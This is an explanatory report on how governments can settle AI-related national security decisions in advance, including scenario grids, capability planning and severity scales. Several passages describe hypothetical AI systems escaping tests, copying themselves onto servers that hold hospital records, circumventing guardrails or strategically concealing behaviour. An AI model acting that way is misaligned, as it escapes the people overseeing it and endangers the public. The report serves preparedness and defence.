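# Planning AI-related national security decisions in advance, and deciding which cases go to the president

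## Why governments settle some AI security decisions in advance

If a foreign intelligence service is copying an AI model out of a private company's data centre, the government may have only hours to decide whether to lock the data centre down. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without paying to train it, and the government can't undo the theft later. If officials first have to arrange a meeting, circulate papers and find out whether the law lets them give a company such an order, the copying will probably be over before they finish.

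To plan these decisions in advance, officials do most of the work before anything happens. They choose situations that could plausibly arise and sort them into categories, so that every situation in a category gets the same response from the same decision-maker. For each category, they settle what the government will do, under which legal authority, and which observable condition (the trigger) starts the response. Hard cases go to the president, prime minister or equivalent leader. A case is hard if it fits no category, fits two that call for opposite responses, or divides the senior officials who must handle it. Governments have long handled hijacked aircraft and nuclear attack in roughly this way.

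*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea for AI. It defines emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats that involve AI, and it works through three scenarios. In the most developed scenario, a company hands its AI research over to its own AI system, progress outruns anyone's understanding of it, and the company loses control. In the others, a foreign power steals the weights of a similar model, and users of a publicly released model bypass its safeguards to develop biological weapons. If a company lost control, the government would halt development of the system, secure its weights and convene AI and security experts within the first 48 hours. The president and senior advisers would handle everything after that, over weeks to years. For theft and public release, the paper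 puts nearly all the effort before the event, because nobody can recall weights once they have been stolen or released.

These arguments rest on hypothetical cases. Wasil and colleagues did not test any plan, and they say the details of their own takeover scenario are unlikely. A more practical weakness is that the 48-hour steps require the power to halt a private company's work, and they don't identify a law that grants it. They leave that question to future research, but note that the government may need this authority before an emergency.

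### Three kinds of decision

Governments face different kinds of decisions when they use AI as a tool, when AI causes a problem, and when they rely on AI to understand what is happening.

Some decisions are about using AI in an operation, such as when a commander wants software to propose targets or an intelligence agency wants an AI agent to break into a foreign network. Because the government initiates these uses, it can decide when there is no crisis which ones to permit and whose approval each one needs, and it can always refrain.

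Responding to harm that an AI system has caused is harder, because the government does not choose when it happens and may not know at first what has happened. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a mild example. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, recalled that the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repetition. This response seems sensible but improvised, because in October 2026 Clayton, as head of a new presidential task force called the Super Intelligence Force, was still working out how companies should report such incidents and how the government should respond.

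The remaining kind of decision is whether to act on advice or warnings from an AI system. Suppose a system alerts a duty officer that an intruder has entered the power grid, and recommends cutting off part of it. The officer formally makes the decision, but has only minutes and cannot retrace how the system reached its output. People also tend to defer to a machine's answer (automation bias). Officials can settle some of this beforehand by deciding how well the system must have done in tests, what independent confirmation the officer needs, and which actions nobody may take based on the system's output alone.

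A single event can require all three. For example, an AI monitor might report an intrusion, the intruder might turn out to be another company's runaway agent, and the quickest countermeasure might be an AI cyber tool. Judging the report, dealing with the company and authorising the tool may well fall to officials in different departments who have never met.

### How a decision normally reaches the president

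In the United States, such a matter moves up through the committees of the National Security Council (NSC), the body that advises the president and coordinates the departments. The formal rules are in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum President Trump issued on 20 January 2025.

1. An agency notices the problem and brings it to a policy coordination committee. Officials of roughly assistant-secretary rank from the interested departments draw up options there, with a member of the NSC staff in the chair.
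2. The Deputies Committee takes over. The second-ranking officials of the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy departments, with advisers from the military and the intelligence agencies, check that the analysis is sound and decide what they can.
3. The Principals Committee, where the department heads meet under the national security adviser, tries to agree. The principals can finish the matter themselves if they reach full consensus and nobody thinks the president needs to see it, or if a statute or the president has already given one of them the decision.
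4. Otherwise the matter goes to the full NSC, which the president chairs.

At the third step, consensus requires every voting member present to back the same option or formally abstain. A single principal can send the issue to the president if they believe the president should consider it. Washington therefore already has a routing rule, which determines which official decides each case based on importance and disagreement, but not urgency.

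Papers, agendas, invitations and records take time at every tier. Trump's memorandum sets no deadline for a decision. Its fixed periods apply to disputes over the minutes, which a member must raise within three business days. The last step, a meeting chaired by the president, is relatively infrequent in most administrations, according to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats.

The delay gives the NSC time for what *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) describes as its main work, reconciling the interests of diplomacy, defence, intelligence and finance before a choice reaches the president. In Curlee's example, if the Pentagon plans an operation without the State Department, the options paper omits the diplomatic ways out and the president never learns of them. Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until the White House removed her in April 2025, so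 she has inside knowledge but also a grievance.

Trump's officials see the NSC's layers of committees as an obstacle. In Axios' *Scoop* (2025), they explained why they were cutting the NSC staff of about 350 by half. They said that passing issues from committee to committee slowed decisions, and that a process designed to settle disputes between agencies had no purpose when the principals got along. Their model was Trump's decision in May 2025 to end sanctions on Syria. He announced it, and the department heads then told their deputies to carry it out, which one official called a "complete reverse workflow". Curlee wrote in July 2026 that regular coordination at the assistant-secretary level had never resumed, though the principals still met.

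Working from the top down is faster, but it depends on a president who already knows what he wants. In an AI emergency, he may be hearing about the AI model involved for the first time.

Britain has a comparable structure. The prime minister chairs a National Security Council of ministers, and senior officials under the National Security Adviser prepare its business. In an emergency, ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, known as COBR.

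### What two presidents have put in writing

American presidents have made some decisions about AI and security in advance, through memoranda that bind federal departments. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. The memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), set three objectives: to lead the development of safe AI, to use it for national security with safeguards, and to build international rules for it.

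Most of what NSM-25 settled in advance concerned the government's own use of AI. Biden ordered a separate framework, subject to approval by the Deputies Committee, that would list prohibited activities and "high-impact" ones requiring testing, human oversight and monitoring. The high-impact list was to cover AI advice as well, when an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious risks, and the memorandum named automation bias among the dangers. NSM-25 went less far on harm from private models. If an agency found that a model could significantly endanger the public, the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, would tell the developer and recommend remedies. The public text includes no further step if the developer declines them.

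Trump replaced NSM-25 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies are to bring in the most advanced models quickly, fit them to their missions and test them, while commanders and agency heads remain answerable for lawful use. Trump also told agencies to make sure no supplier can switch off a system they depend on, and ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

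Observers disagree about which way NSPM-11 moved policy. In its *Fact Sheet*, the White House accused NSM-25 of burdening AI adoption with ideological mandates and encouraging dependence on single vendors. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution, partly because advanced models circumvented their guardrails and partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the Pentagon might use the company's model. Both readings can be right, because the administration compares NSPM-11 with Biden's memorandum, while Klare compares it with Trump's own hands-off orders of 2025.

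The public part of NSPM-11 contains little guidance for emergencies. It defines "AI incident response" to cover preparation for and recovery from malfunctions, attacks and data leaks in AI systems, but no instruction in the published text uses the term. The definition also fits a malfunctioning government system better than a company's agent that works properly but does harm elsewhere. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and it may contain the missing instructions.

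### The case for deciding in advance

The obvious reason to decide in advance is to respond faster. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the government may have only days or weeks to respond to an AI emergency. If a theft is in progress, even a few days is too long. If the principals have already agreed what to do once a trigger is met, the officer on duty can begin before they are able to speak on a secure line.

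Planning in advance also improves the legal work. A lawyer who has to decide within hours whether the government may order a company to stop a training run only has time to approve or block the order. With six months, the lawyer can discover that no statute fits, and the administration can ask Congress for one. Curlee points to the March 2025 group chat in which Trump's principals used a commercial messaging app to discuss strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. In the transcript, the principals, who were in a hurry, never mentioned a legal review, though one may have taken place elsewhere.

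Deciding in advance means governments treat similar cases the same way, whichever company is involved and whoever spoke to the president last. The Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* recounts how a White House team negotiated for months over an order to subject AI models to extended government review. In May 2026 Trump dropped the order after a last-minute call from his adviser David Sacks, surprising his chief of staff and his treasury secretary. He later signed a slimmer version. That policy dispute was not urgent. Letting the last phone call determine a decision is worse when time is short, and companies cannot prepare for a decision made that way.

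Planning in advance also settles who is responsible. Wasil and colleagues imagine a staffer who receives an alarming report about a model and does not know where to send it. A senior official eventually sees the report but sets it aside, lacking the background to understand why a system that speeds up AI research is a security problem. A written plan gives the staffer someone to call and Congress someone to question afterwards.

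In Curlee's account, the 2026 war with Iran shows how a lack of planning can do harm even when the president has been warned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Trump that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, but he had no worked-out response. The United States launched strikes on 28 February without charter flights in position for the roughly half a million Americans in the region, and the State Department did not urge them to leave until two days later, when airspace across the region had closed.

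### The case for judging each case as it comes

Plans describe the emergencies that planners could imagine. None of the scenarios that Wasil and colleagues published in 2024 closely resembles an AI agent that half-completes visa forms, which is at most faintly related to their loss-of-control scenario. They also did not foresee the question officials faced in December 2026 of whether AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed a threat. Someone had to examine those discoveries to judge them, and the administration repeated its assessment that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

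Matching an event to the wrong category in a plan can do more damage than finding no match, because an official with no plan at least has to examine the situation. Once an event has a label, the people on duty quickly carry out the steps planned for that label, since the plan was meant to save time. If those steps include shutting down a model, they may shut down one that hospitals rely on or that defenders are using to repel the attack.

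Deciding in advance can also take the choice away from the person elected to make it. Voters elect a president to make grave decisions and can remove him for making them badly. A response that officials drafted two years earlier, perhaps under a president of the other party, moves the choice to people nobody elected. The usual answer is that the president approves the plan, but signing a page about a hypothetical event involves little real decision, and a leader who has signed forty such pages has not really considered any of them. On this view, the elected president in the case of the dropped order was exercising judgement when he changed his mind after a late objection, then changed it again after hearing from his other advisers. The replacement of NSM-25 by NSPM-11 after nineteen months also supports this view, since a new president has little reason to feel bound by his predecessor's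 answers.

Settling decisions in advance also weakens a government's bargaining position. A rival who learns what would trigger a response can do everything short of it, and a president who has promised a response must either carry it out or be seen to back down. Keeping the trigger secret protects against the first danger but removes any deterrent effect. Planning is harder still for the later stages of an AI crisis, because the right move depends on what the other side will accept. Wasil and colleagues suggest that after a near loss of control, the United States might seek a treaty with China, or might build a national project and restrict China's access to computing power. The choice would depend on whether China would cooperate and whether anyone could verify it, so planners cannot make it ahead of time. Even their proposed public warning against stealing model weights does not specify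 a penalty. The United States would declare that it regards an attempt as a threat to its security and would "respond accordingly".

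## Choosing the situations to plan for

Governments can spend years planning for the wrong emergency, as Britain and the United States both have. British officials planned for a severe influenza pandemic and then faced COVID-19 instead. American officials built national preparedness around fifteen scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism, and kept using them after the threats had changed.

### Britain's influenza plan

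From 2005 until just before COVID-19, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, they grouped similar risks and represented each group with one "reasonable worst case", a bad but plausible event. They wrote two for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. A new disease other than influenza made 2,000 people ill and killed 200, because officials had modelled it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. They had no scenario for a new disease that was not influenza but spread just as widely.

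Before COVID-19, British officials had assumed that contact tracing would stop a small outbreak and that nothing would stop a large one, so nobody had built a tracing system that could grow to cover the country. In its 2011 influenza strategy, the Department of Health aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first fifteen weeks of a pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers all but abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown.

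One explanation is that officials had planned for the wrong disease. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, blame the failure to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that the bigger error was planning to manage mass illness rather than prevent it. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it in place. But his explanation matters more to anyone writing scenarios, because a more accurate virus would have helped little if the scenario still ended with an estimated death toll. Hallett found that the strategy described what to expect but not what anyone should do about it.

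The rules for entering the national risk assessment also kept the set of situations narrow. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. In 2019, they left out any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. Many AI scenarios would probably meet these thresholds if anyone could calculate the odds, but officials have to estimate the chance that an unprecedented event will happen within the next year or two. Mengesha and colleagues add that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that slowly influences other dangers, so an AI emergency has no entry of its own. Hallett wants officials to give likelihood less weight and to plan for unlikely events too.

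### The US National Planning Scenarios

In the mid-2000s the White House's Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security drew up fifteen National Planning Scenarios, covering terrorist attacks, natural disasters and other emergencies. Planners identified about 1,600 tasks that these events would require and grouped them into capabilities that federal, state and local agencies should collectively have. The 2007 list had 37 capabilities. Because the list came from the scenarios (Department of Homeland Security, 2009), any imbalance among the scenarios would affect what a fire service or a state health department prepared for.

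Mengesha and colleagues count twelve terrorism scenarios among the fifteen and argue that this skewed the capability list. They don't show how much money or equipment was misallocated as a result, and many capabilities, such as mass medical care, are useful after either a bombing or an earthquake. They also object that officials kept deriving capabilities from the set as it aged. The drafters had warned in their introduction, which the security news site OODA Loop reproduces, that the scenarios might need revision to keep up with the threat.

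AI scenarios go out of date quickly. The UK Government Office for Science developed a set in 2023, published it only in April 2025, and replaced it in 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*.

### Building a set

Officials first need to decide what the scenarios are for. The Government Office for Science describes five ways AI might develop by 2030, so that departments can test their assumptions against each. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* does something similar for Europe, with five scenarios that vary in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor dominates. Each scenario has two possible endings. A minister could use either set to judge whether a ten-year investment makes sense. A duty officer could not use them on the night a model's weights are stolen, because they describe general conditions, such as fast AI progress, rather than a specific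 event. Scenarios for planning decisions need to start with such an event, as in the exercises where RAND, an American research organisation, gives people playing the principals an acute crisis to resolve.

The next step is to list the classes of threat. Officials can take many of these from published work. For example, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects twelve scenarios about loss of control alone. Officials can also ask colleagues. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a single day that the Canadian think tank spent with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister. But published lists mostly cover harm that AI might cause. A government also has to decide when to use AI and when to act on AI warnings, so it should add classes for those decisions. One such case is an AI monitor reporting an incoming attack that nobody else can see.

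Within each class, officials vary the features that would change the decision. They test a feature by changing it and asking whether the same official would still do the same thing. The day of the week on which an attack on a power station begins makes no difference, but it matters a great deal whether the attacker's model is on one company's servers or on thousands of private computers, because in the first case the government can give the company an order. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the effect of this change. Halfway through, a freely downloadable rival model appeared, and the players lost the leverage they had been relying on.

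Finally, each scenario must require officials to make a decision. "AI-enabled attacks severely disrupt hospitals" doesn't, because everyone can agree that this is bad without deciding anything. Suppose instead that a cloud provider calls at two in the morning to report that an unreleased AI model has copied itself onto rented servers, which also hold patient records for three hospitals. The provider will switch the servers off within the hour if the government orders it to, but wants the order in writing from someone with the authority to give it. Officials now have to say who has that authority, under which law, and whether they would accept the disruption to the hospitals. Mengesha and colleagues use a similar escape to point out that officials can work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it and what powers would stop it without estimating how likely it is.

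### A grid of scenarios

Even careful planners tend to list the emergencies they already have in mind. Mengesha and colleagues, five researchers in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, try to limit this by choosing the features of scenarios first and then looking for a scenario to fit every combination. They chose four threat classes that other researchers regard as especially serious, and gave each class three features, each with two possible values.

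| Threat class | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI capability in few hands or many? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration (someone uses AI to gain excessive control) | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act alone, or does a person approve the action? |
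| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Is the capability in few hands or many? |
| AI and cyber | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the capability in few hands or many? | Does the AI act alone, or does a person approve the action? |

Three features with two values each give 8 combinations per class. The researchers use six features altogether, but varying all six in every class would give 64 combinations per class and 256 in total, too many for a committee to work through. If several published scenarios fit the same combination, the researchers keep the most severe one.

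The cyber class shows how this works. The situations and choices below are invented for illustration.

| Intended? | Capability | Who acts | Situation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few hands | AI alone | A foreign military's agents attack the power grid faster than its own officers can follow. | Let the government's AI tools hit back at the same speed, or keep a person in control and lose time? |
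| Yes | Few hands | Person approves | Foreign spies use a secret model to enter water utilities, but have damaged nothing. | Throw them out, or watch them and learn what they want? |
| Yes | Many hands | AI alone | Criminals release self-spreading agents built on a downloadable model. | Order cloud companies to cut off everyone running that model, including lawful users? |
| Yes | Many hands | Person approves | Hundreds of gangs use the same model to extort hospitals. | Leave it to the police, or bring in the military's cyber forces? |
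| No | Few hands | AI alone | A company's agents escape a test and break into other firms' networks. | Stop the one test, or all of the company's models? |
| No | Few hands | Person approves | An engineer accepts a faulty AI-written change, and emergency calls fail in three regions. | Force other operators to switch off the same tool before knowing the cause? |
| No | Many hands | AI alone | Different firms' maintenance agents react to one another and jam a payment system. | Disconnect thousands of businesses at once? |
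| No | Many hands | Person approves | Programmers everywhere have accepted the same flawed code from AI assistants. | Warn the public and alert attackers, or repair the most important systems quietly first? |

Without a grid, planners would probably have written the first and fifth rows, which resemble a war and a runaway AI. They might have missed the seventh, where nobody attacks anyone and there isn't a single company to call. A grid helps planners find such cases, but it can still miss things. Someone has to choose the features, and if each has only two values, very different events can get the same label. For example, an escaped agent that reads files and one that shuts down a port both count as "unintended". The preference for severe cases also excludes minor ones, such as the AI agents that filed incomplete visa applications in 2026, although officials may well handle many minor incidents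 before they see a catastrophe. A government could fix this by keeping one mild scenario per class.

Mengesha and colleagues put the full matrix at 65 government capabilities by 28 scenarios, although four classes of eight should give 32. They never explain the missing four. The 28 doesn't look like a misprint, because they report that two capabilities met one test in .04 and .32 of scenarios. Those figures match 1 and 9 out of 28, but no whole number out of 32 rounds to either. One chart caption gives 29 scenarios, so the collection may have changed while they worked. Most likely, some combinations stayed empty because the researchers took every scenario from published sources. It is hard to think of a scenario in which, say, somebody without authority accidentally gains excessive power through AI.

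If so, the empty combinations deserve more attention than the paper gives them. COVID-19 fell into a combination that British planners had left empty, a large outbreak of a disease other than influenza. When officials can't find a scenario for a combination, they should write one themselves or record why they think that combination can't happen.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues built their grid for capability-based planning, in which a government prepares abilities useful in many situations instead of full plans for the few it expects. They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing (action) a model's deployment (target). Raters then judge each capability against each scenario.

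1. They divide the scenario into a series of moments.
2. They find the first moment at which three things are true: the scenario has created a need for the capability, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action can reach its target.
3. They judge the action as if the government took it then. It may have a negligible, partial or major effect, and its harm to others may be low, significant or severe. They also decide whether the response would fail without it.
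4. They ask whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time. For this they move forward to the last moment before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful.

In the cyber grid's case of criminals' self-spreading agents, for example, raters might judge an order requiring cloud companies to cut off the model. The need is clear, so the capability applies. The effect might be partial, because copies also run on private machines, and the harm might be significant, because lawful users would lose their service. If the government has never arranged such an order with the companies, it probably can't improvise one in time.

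Decision-makers can then choose what counts as a pass and score each capability by the share of scenarios in which it passes. Under the rule the researchers call "no-regret", a capability passes in any scenario where it applies, has at least a partial effect and does no severe harm. The cut-off order would pass under this rule, but not under a stricter one that counts only major effects. Likely scenarios get no extra weight. This avoids guesswork about probabilities, but the researchers acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then determines how much each kind of scenario counts. Having twelve terrorism scenarios out of fifteen would skew these scores, just as it skewed the American list.

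In the pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of the matrix's 65 capabilities, each at most twice, because they ran out of working hours. They did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts, and they call their evidence underpowered. They suggest that language models could do some of the scoring, once someone has checked the models against expert judgement.

Subject to those limits, the most useful result is the researchers' judgement that a government could not count on improvising 12 of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration, against 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyber. This ordering is plausible even if the figures are rough, since governments already have public health agencies and cyber defence centres, but have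 never had to contain an AI system that its developer can't control.

Loss-of-control scenarios also needed the most capabilities together, up to 12 of the 13. If all 12 are indispensable, a government with 11 may be little better off than one with none. A government with a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready would have all 12 only about 28 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent. But the count depends heavily on one question, whether the response would fail without the capability, and raters can easily say yes about a crisis nobody has experienced. With only one or two raters answering, the count is better evidence that responses to loss of control have many connected parts than that any particular part is essential.

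The ratings differed about as much between scenarios in the same class as between classes. If a larger study confirms this, officials can infer little about what they will need from a label such as "cyber incident", and more from the features in the grid. One scenario, about winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), had no indispensable capability. The researchers suspect that either their list has a gap or the problem isn't one of emergency response. The second seems more likely, because a leader deciding whether to join or slow such a race mainly needs a judgement, which more emergency equipment won't supply.

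Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came first under nearly every decision rule. The exception was the strict rule that counts only major effects, under which mobilising institutions passed in 1 scenario and containing a model's deployment passed in 9. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, while containment has a major effect in fewer of them. A government would want both, but it can start on coordination before its officials agree on how much risk to accept.

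### Scenarios or capabilities?

Supporters of capability-based planning argue that no emergency unfolds exactly as planners expect, so money spent on a detailed plan for one is mostly wasted. Several senior British officials came round to this view after COVID-19. Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant at the health department, told the inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period" and that his department now thought in terms of flexible capabilities. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, thought it impossible to keep a specific response ready for everything that might happen.

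The other argument against planning for more situations is that it takes too many resources. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, said it didn't have the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. The Treasury said much the same about detailed economic plans. Their objection has some force, since the researchers got through only a fifth of their matrix. But Britain spent at least some of its effort on the wrong things. It had a detailed scenario for influenza, and a second pandemic scenario would have cost very little compared with the £376 billion or more that the government is estimated to have spent because of COVID-19.

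The objection to capability-based planning is that having a capability does not settle who may use it, or when. The lockdown of March 2020 is good evidence of this. The government turned out to be able to order people to stay at home, but according to the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, it had no guideline for when to do so and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. Hallett recommends a strategy that covers a wide range of scenarios, sets out possible responses to each with their costs, and lists the skills and equipment they need, so she does not side with officials who would replace plans with capabilities. In a slow crisis, ministers can settle the remaining questions as they go, but when a model is copying itself to new servers, the ability to cut it off is not much use if nobody knows they are allowed to order it.

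Mengesha and colleagues accept part of this. They want governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis beforehand. That settles who coordinates, but not who may order a hospital's servers shut down. They deliberately leave out triggers and call this a real limit, because their method shows which capabilities a government should have, but not when to invest in those it might need later. Mengesha, the lead author, goes further in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) and argues for precommitment and shared protocols. The paper's reasoning is that too little preparation happens because everyone benefits from it while only a few bear its cost.

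The two approaches overlap more than their supporters suggest. Capability-based planners need scenarios to find out which capabilities matter, and they began both the American list and the AI pilot by writing some. The supporters disagree mainly about what officials should write down afterwards. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, offers a compromise in which governments prepare response modules and combine them to suit the crisis. This would have helped in 2020, when contact tracing designed for small outbreaks could have been one module in a larger response. Someone still has to choose the modules, so each one needs a named person who can order its use.

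To rate a capability, the raters have to identify the moment at which a well-meaning government would know that it should act and agree to do so. They use this moment only to judge how effective the action would be. Officials using the same grid could also record what someone would be able to observe at that moment and who would have to agree. With little extra work, this would give them a first draft of a trigger and a decision-maker for each action. They don't need to do this for all 28 or 32 scenarios at once. The best ones to start with are those where the effects of a late decision can't be undone, such as the theft of a model's weights. Where events would unfold over months, a government can rely on flexible capabilities and decide when it knows more.

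## Sorting situations into categories

Officials can write one plan for several scenarios if those scenarios require the same action and the same person can order it. For example, if someone is copying a model's weights, somebody has to cut the data centre's outside connections, whether the thief is a spy or a dismissed engineer. Both events can go in one category, although one is espionage and the other an ordinary crime. Events that look alike may also need separate categories, such as an escaped agent on one company's servers and the same agent on thousands of private computers.

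### What a category has to do

The officer on duty has to be able to categorize an event using facts available in the first hour or so. "Attack by a foreign state" is a poor category because investigators may need weeks to find out who is behind an intrusion. A more usable one is "model weights are leaving a data centre and nobody has confirmed that the transfer has stopped", because a network engineer can see the transfer as it happens.

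Every event in a category gets the same response, so "loss of control" is too broad to be a category. It covers both the test agents that partly filled in visa forms in 2026 and a model that copies itself onto servers holding hospital records. Calling the developer may be enough to deal with the visa forms, but it won't remove the model from the hospitals' servers.

The categories should leave few events on a boundary, or officials will spend the first hour arguing about which category applies. Officials can test this easily by giving several colleagues written descriptions of the same twenty events, including only the facts known early on, and having each person sort them alone. Disagreement is harmless where two neighbouring categories begin with the same steps. The wording needs the most care where one category calls for watching and the next calls for shutting down a company's models.

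These requirements conflict. Narrow categories make it easier to agree on one response for each, but the officer needs more facts to choose between them, and there are more boundaries to argue about.

### Five ways to sort

Most governments sort incidents by severity, which roughly indicates how many people to alert and how senior they should be. In the first hours, though, officials mostly have to predict how severe an incident will become. A theft of model weights has injured nobody when it is detected, and may look less serious than a broken payment system. Two equally severe incidents can also need opposite responses, if one requires switching off a model and the other requires keeping a defensive model running.

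Sorting situations by cause helps a government choose its later response, because it arrests criminals, retaliates against states and asks companies to repair faults. But officials often don't know the cause when they have to act. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez et al., 2026) considers 27 possible criteria for deciding when a country should involve others in an AI incident, and rejects intent partly because assessors can rarely determine it early on. International health rules likewise require countries to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Intent works well as a feature of the scenario grid that Mengesha and colleagues built, because the person inventing a scenario decides what the intent is.

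The time available largely determines who can decide. If the damage will be complete in ten minutes, someone must already have permission to act. Gomez and colleagues treat speed as making a case urgent, but not as settling whether to escalate it. That seems right, since an influence campaign lasting a year may do more harm than an attack lasting an hour. A government's own categories still have to include speed, because some decision-makers can't act in time. An attacker can exploit this by creating false urgency, so officials should ask what becomes impossible if they wait.

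Reversibility applies to both the harm and the government's response. Considering them together gives four cases, with examples invented here.

| | The response can be undone | The response can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm can be undone** | Officials can afford a mistake either way. A government chatbot gives wrong tax advice, and the agency can suspend it for a day. | Officials should wait for better evidence. An agent is defacing public websites, and the military could destroy the foreign server it runs on. |
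| **The harm can't be undone** | Officials should act first and investigate afterwards. Weights are leaving a data centre, and the operator can disconnect it. | This is a hard case for the leader. An AI-run attack is about to cause deaths, and only a strike on a foreign data centre would stop it. |

Officials may not know at first whether harm is permanent. Gomez and colleagues split the question into four stages, in the order in which someone can answer them:

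1. Can anyone stop the harmful process? Assessors can usually tell within hours.
2. Can the people responsible regain the ability to direct or shut down the system? This may take days or weeks to find out.
3. Can they restore the model and its data to their earlier state? This may take weeks or months.
4. Can institutions, markets and public trust recover? Nobody may know for years.

At each stage, assessors estimate *D*, the fraction of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If control is permanently lost, *D* is 1 at the later stages too, because nobody can repair a system they can't direct. The early decision depends on what the researchers call *D*-ceiling, the highest value of *D* consistent with the first reports.

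The paper illustrates the stages with a network of Russian websites that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, which AI models then learn from in training. Companies can block individual sites, but removing what the models have already learned would take coordinated retraining across the industry. The stages give assessors useful questions to ask, even if the numbers are mostly guesses. For almost any AI incident, an assessor can imagine a worst case that scores 1 at the last stage, so a government that applied *D*-ceiling literally there would put nearly every incident in its top category.

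The remaining option is to sort situations by legal basis. A company may refuse an order that no statute supports, and some responses are lawful only if a legal test is met. Cyber Policy Portal's *Cyber Incident Classification* describes a French scale for cyber incidents that includes whether an incident amounts to an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which concerns self-defence. But legal tests tend to require facts that are not known until late. The EU's AI Act counts certain breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as serious incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that before an engineer could use that definition to trigger an alarm, someone would have to list the obligations, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in the data. Recording the legal authority beside each planned response is more practical than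 sorting events by it.

In the first hour, sorting situations by time and reversibility is therefore more useful than sorting them by the other criteria. Severity helps officials decide how many people and how much money to commit. They can consider the cause later, unless it changes the first step.

### Severity scales

The Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which US federal cyber centres adopted under a 2016 presidential directive (PPD-41), rates incidents from 0 to 5. According to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the schema gives departments a common view of how severe an incident is, how urgent the response is, how senior its coordinators need to be and how much investment it requires. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, use the same numbers, names and colours for loss of control.

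| Level | US cyber schema | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low (green) | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
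| 2, medium (yellow) | May affect one of these | Several research findings point to the same sign, or isolated incidents occur in real use |
| 3, high (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on one of these | Incidents follow a pattern across deployments, two or more signs occur together, or signs become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact on one of these, leaving out public confidence | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
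| 5, emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, national government or lives | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The American levels differ mainly in their adjectives and degrees of likelihood, so two competent officers could easily disagree over whether an impact will be "demonstrable" or "significant". CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from the University of Maryland, makes this complaint about PPD-41, which it says did not properly distinguish between types of incident or give a standard method for ranking them.

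The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a method for scoring incidents. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the affected agency reports what it knows, and CISA's analysts judge the attacker, the potential impact and how far other sectors depend on the victim. They combine the answers into a weighted average between 0 and 100, as Cyber Policy Portal explains, and the score determines the incident's colour.

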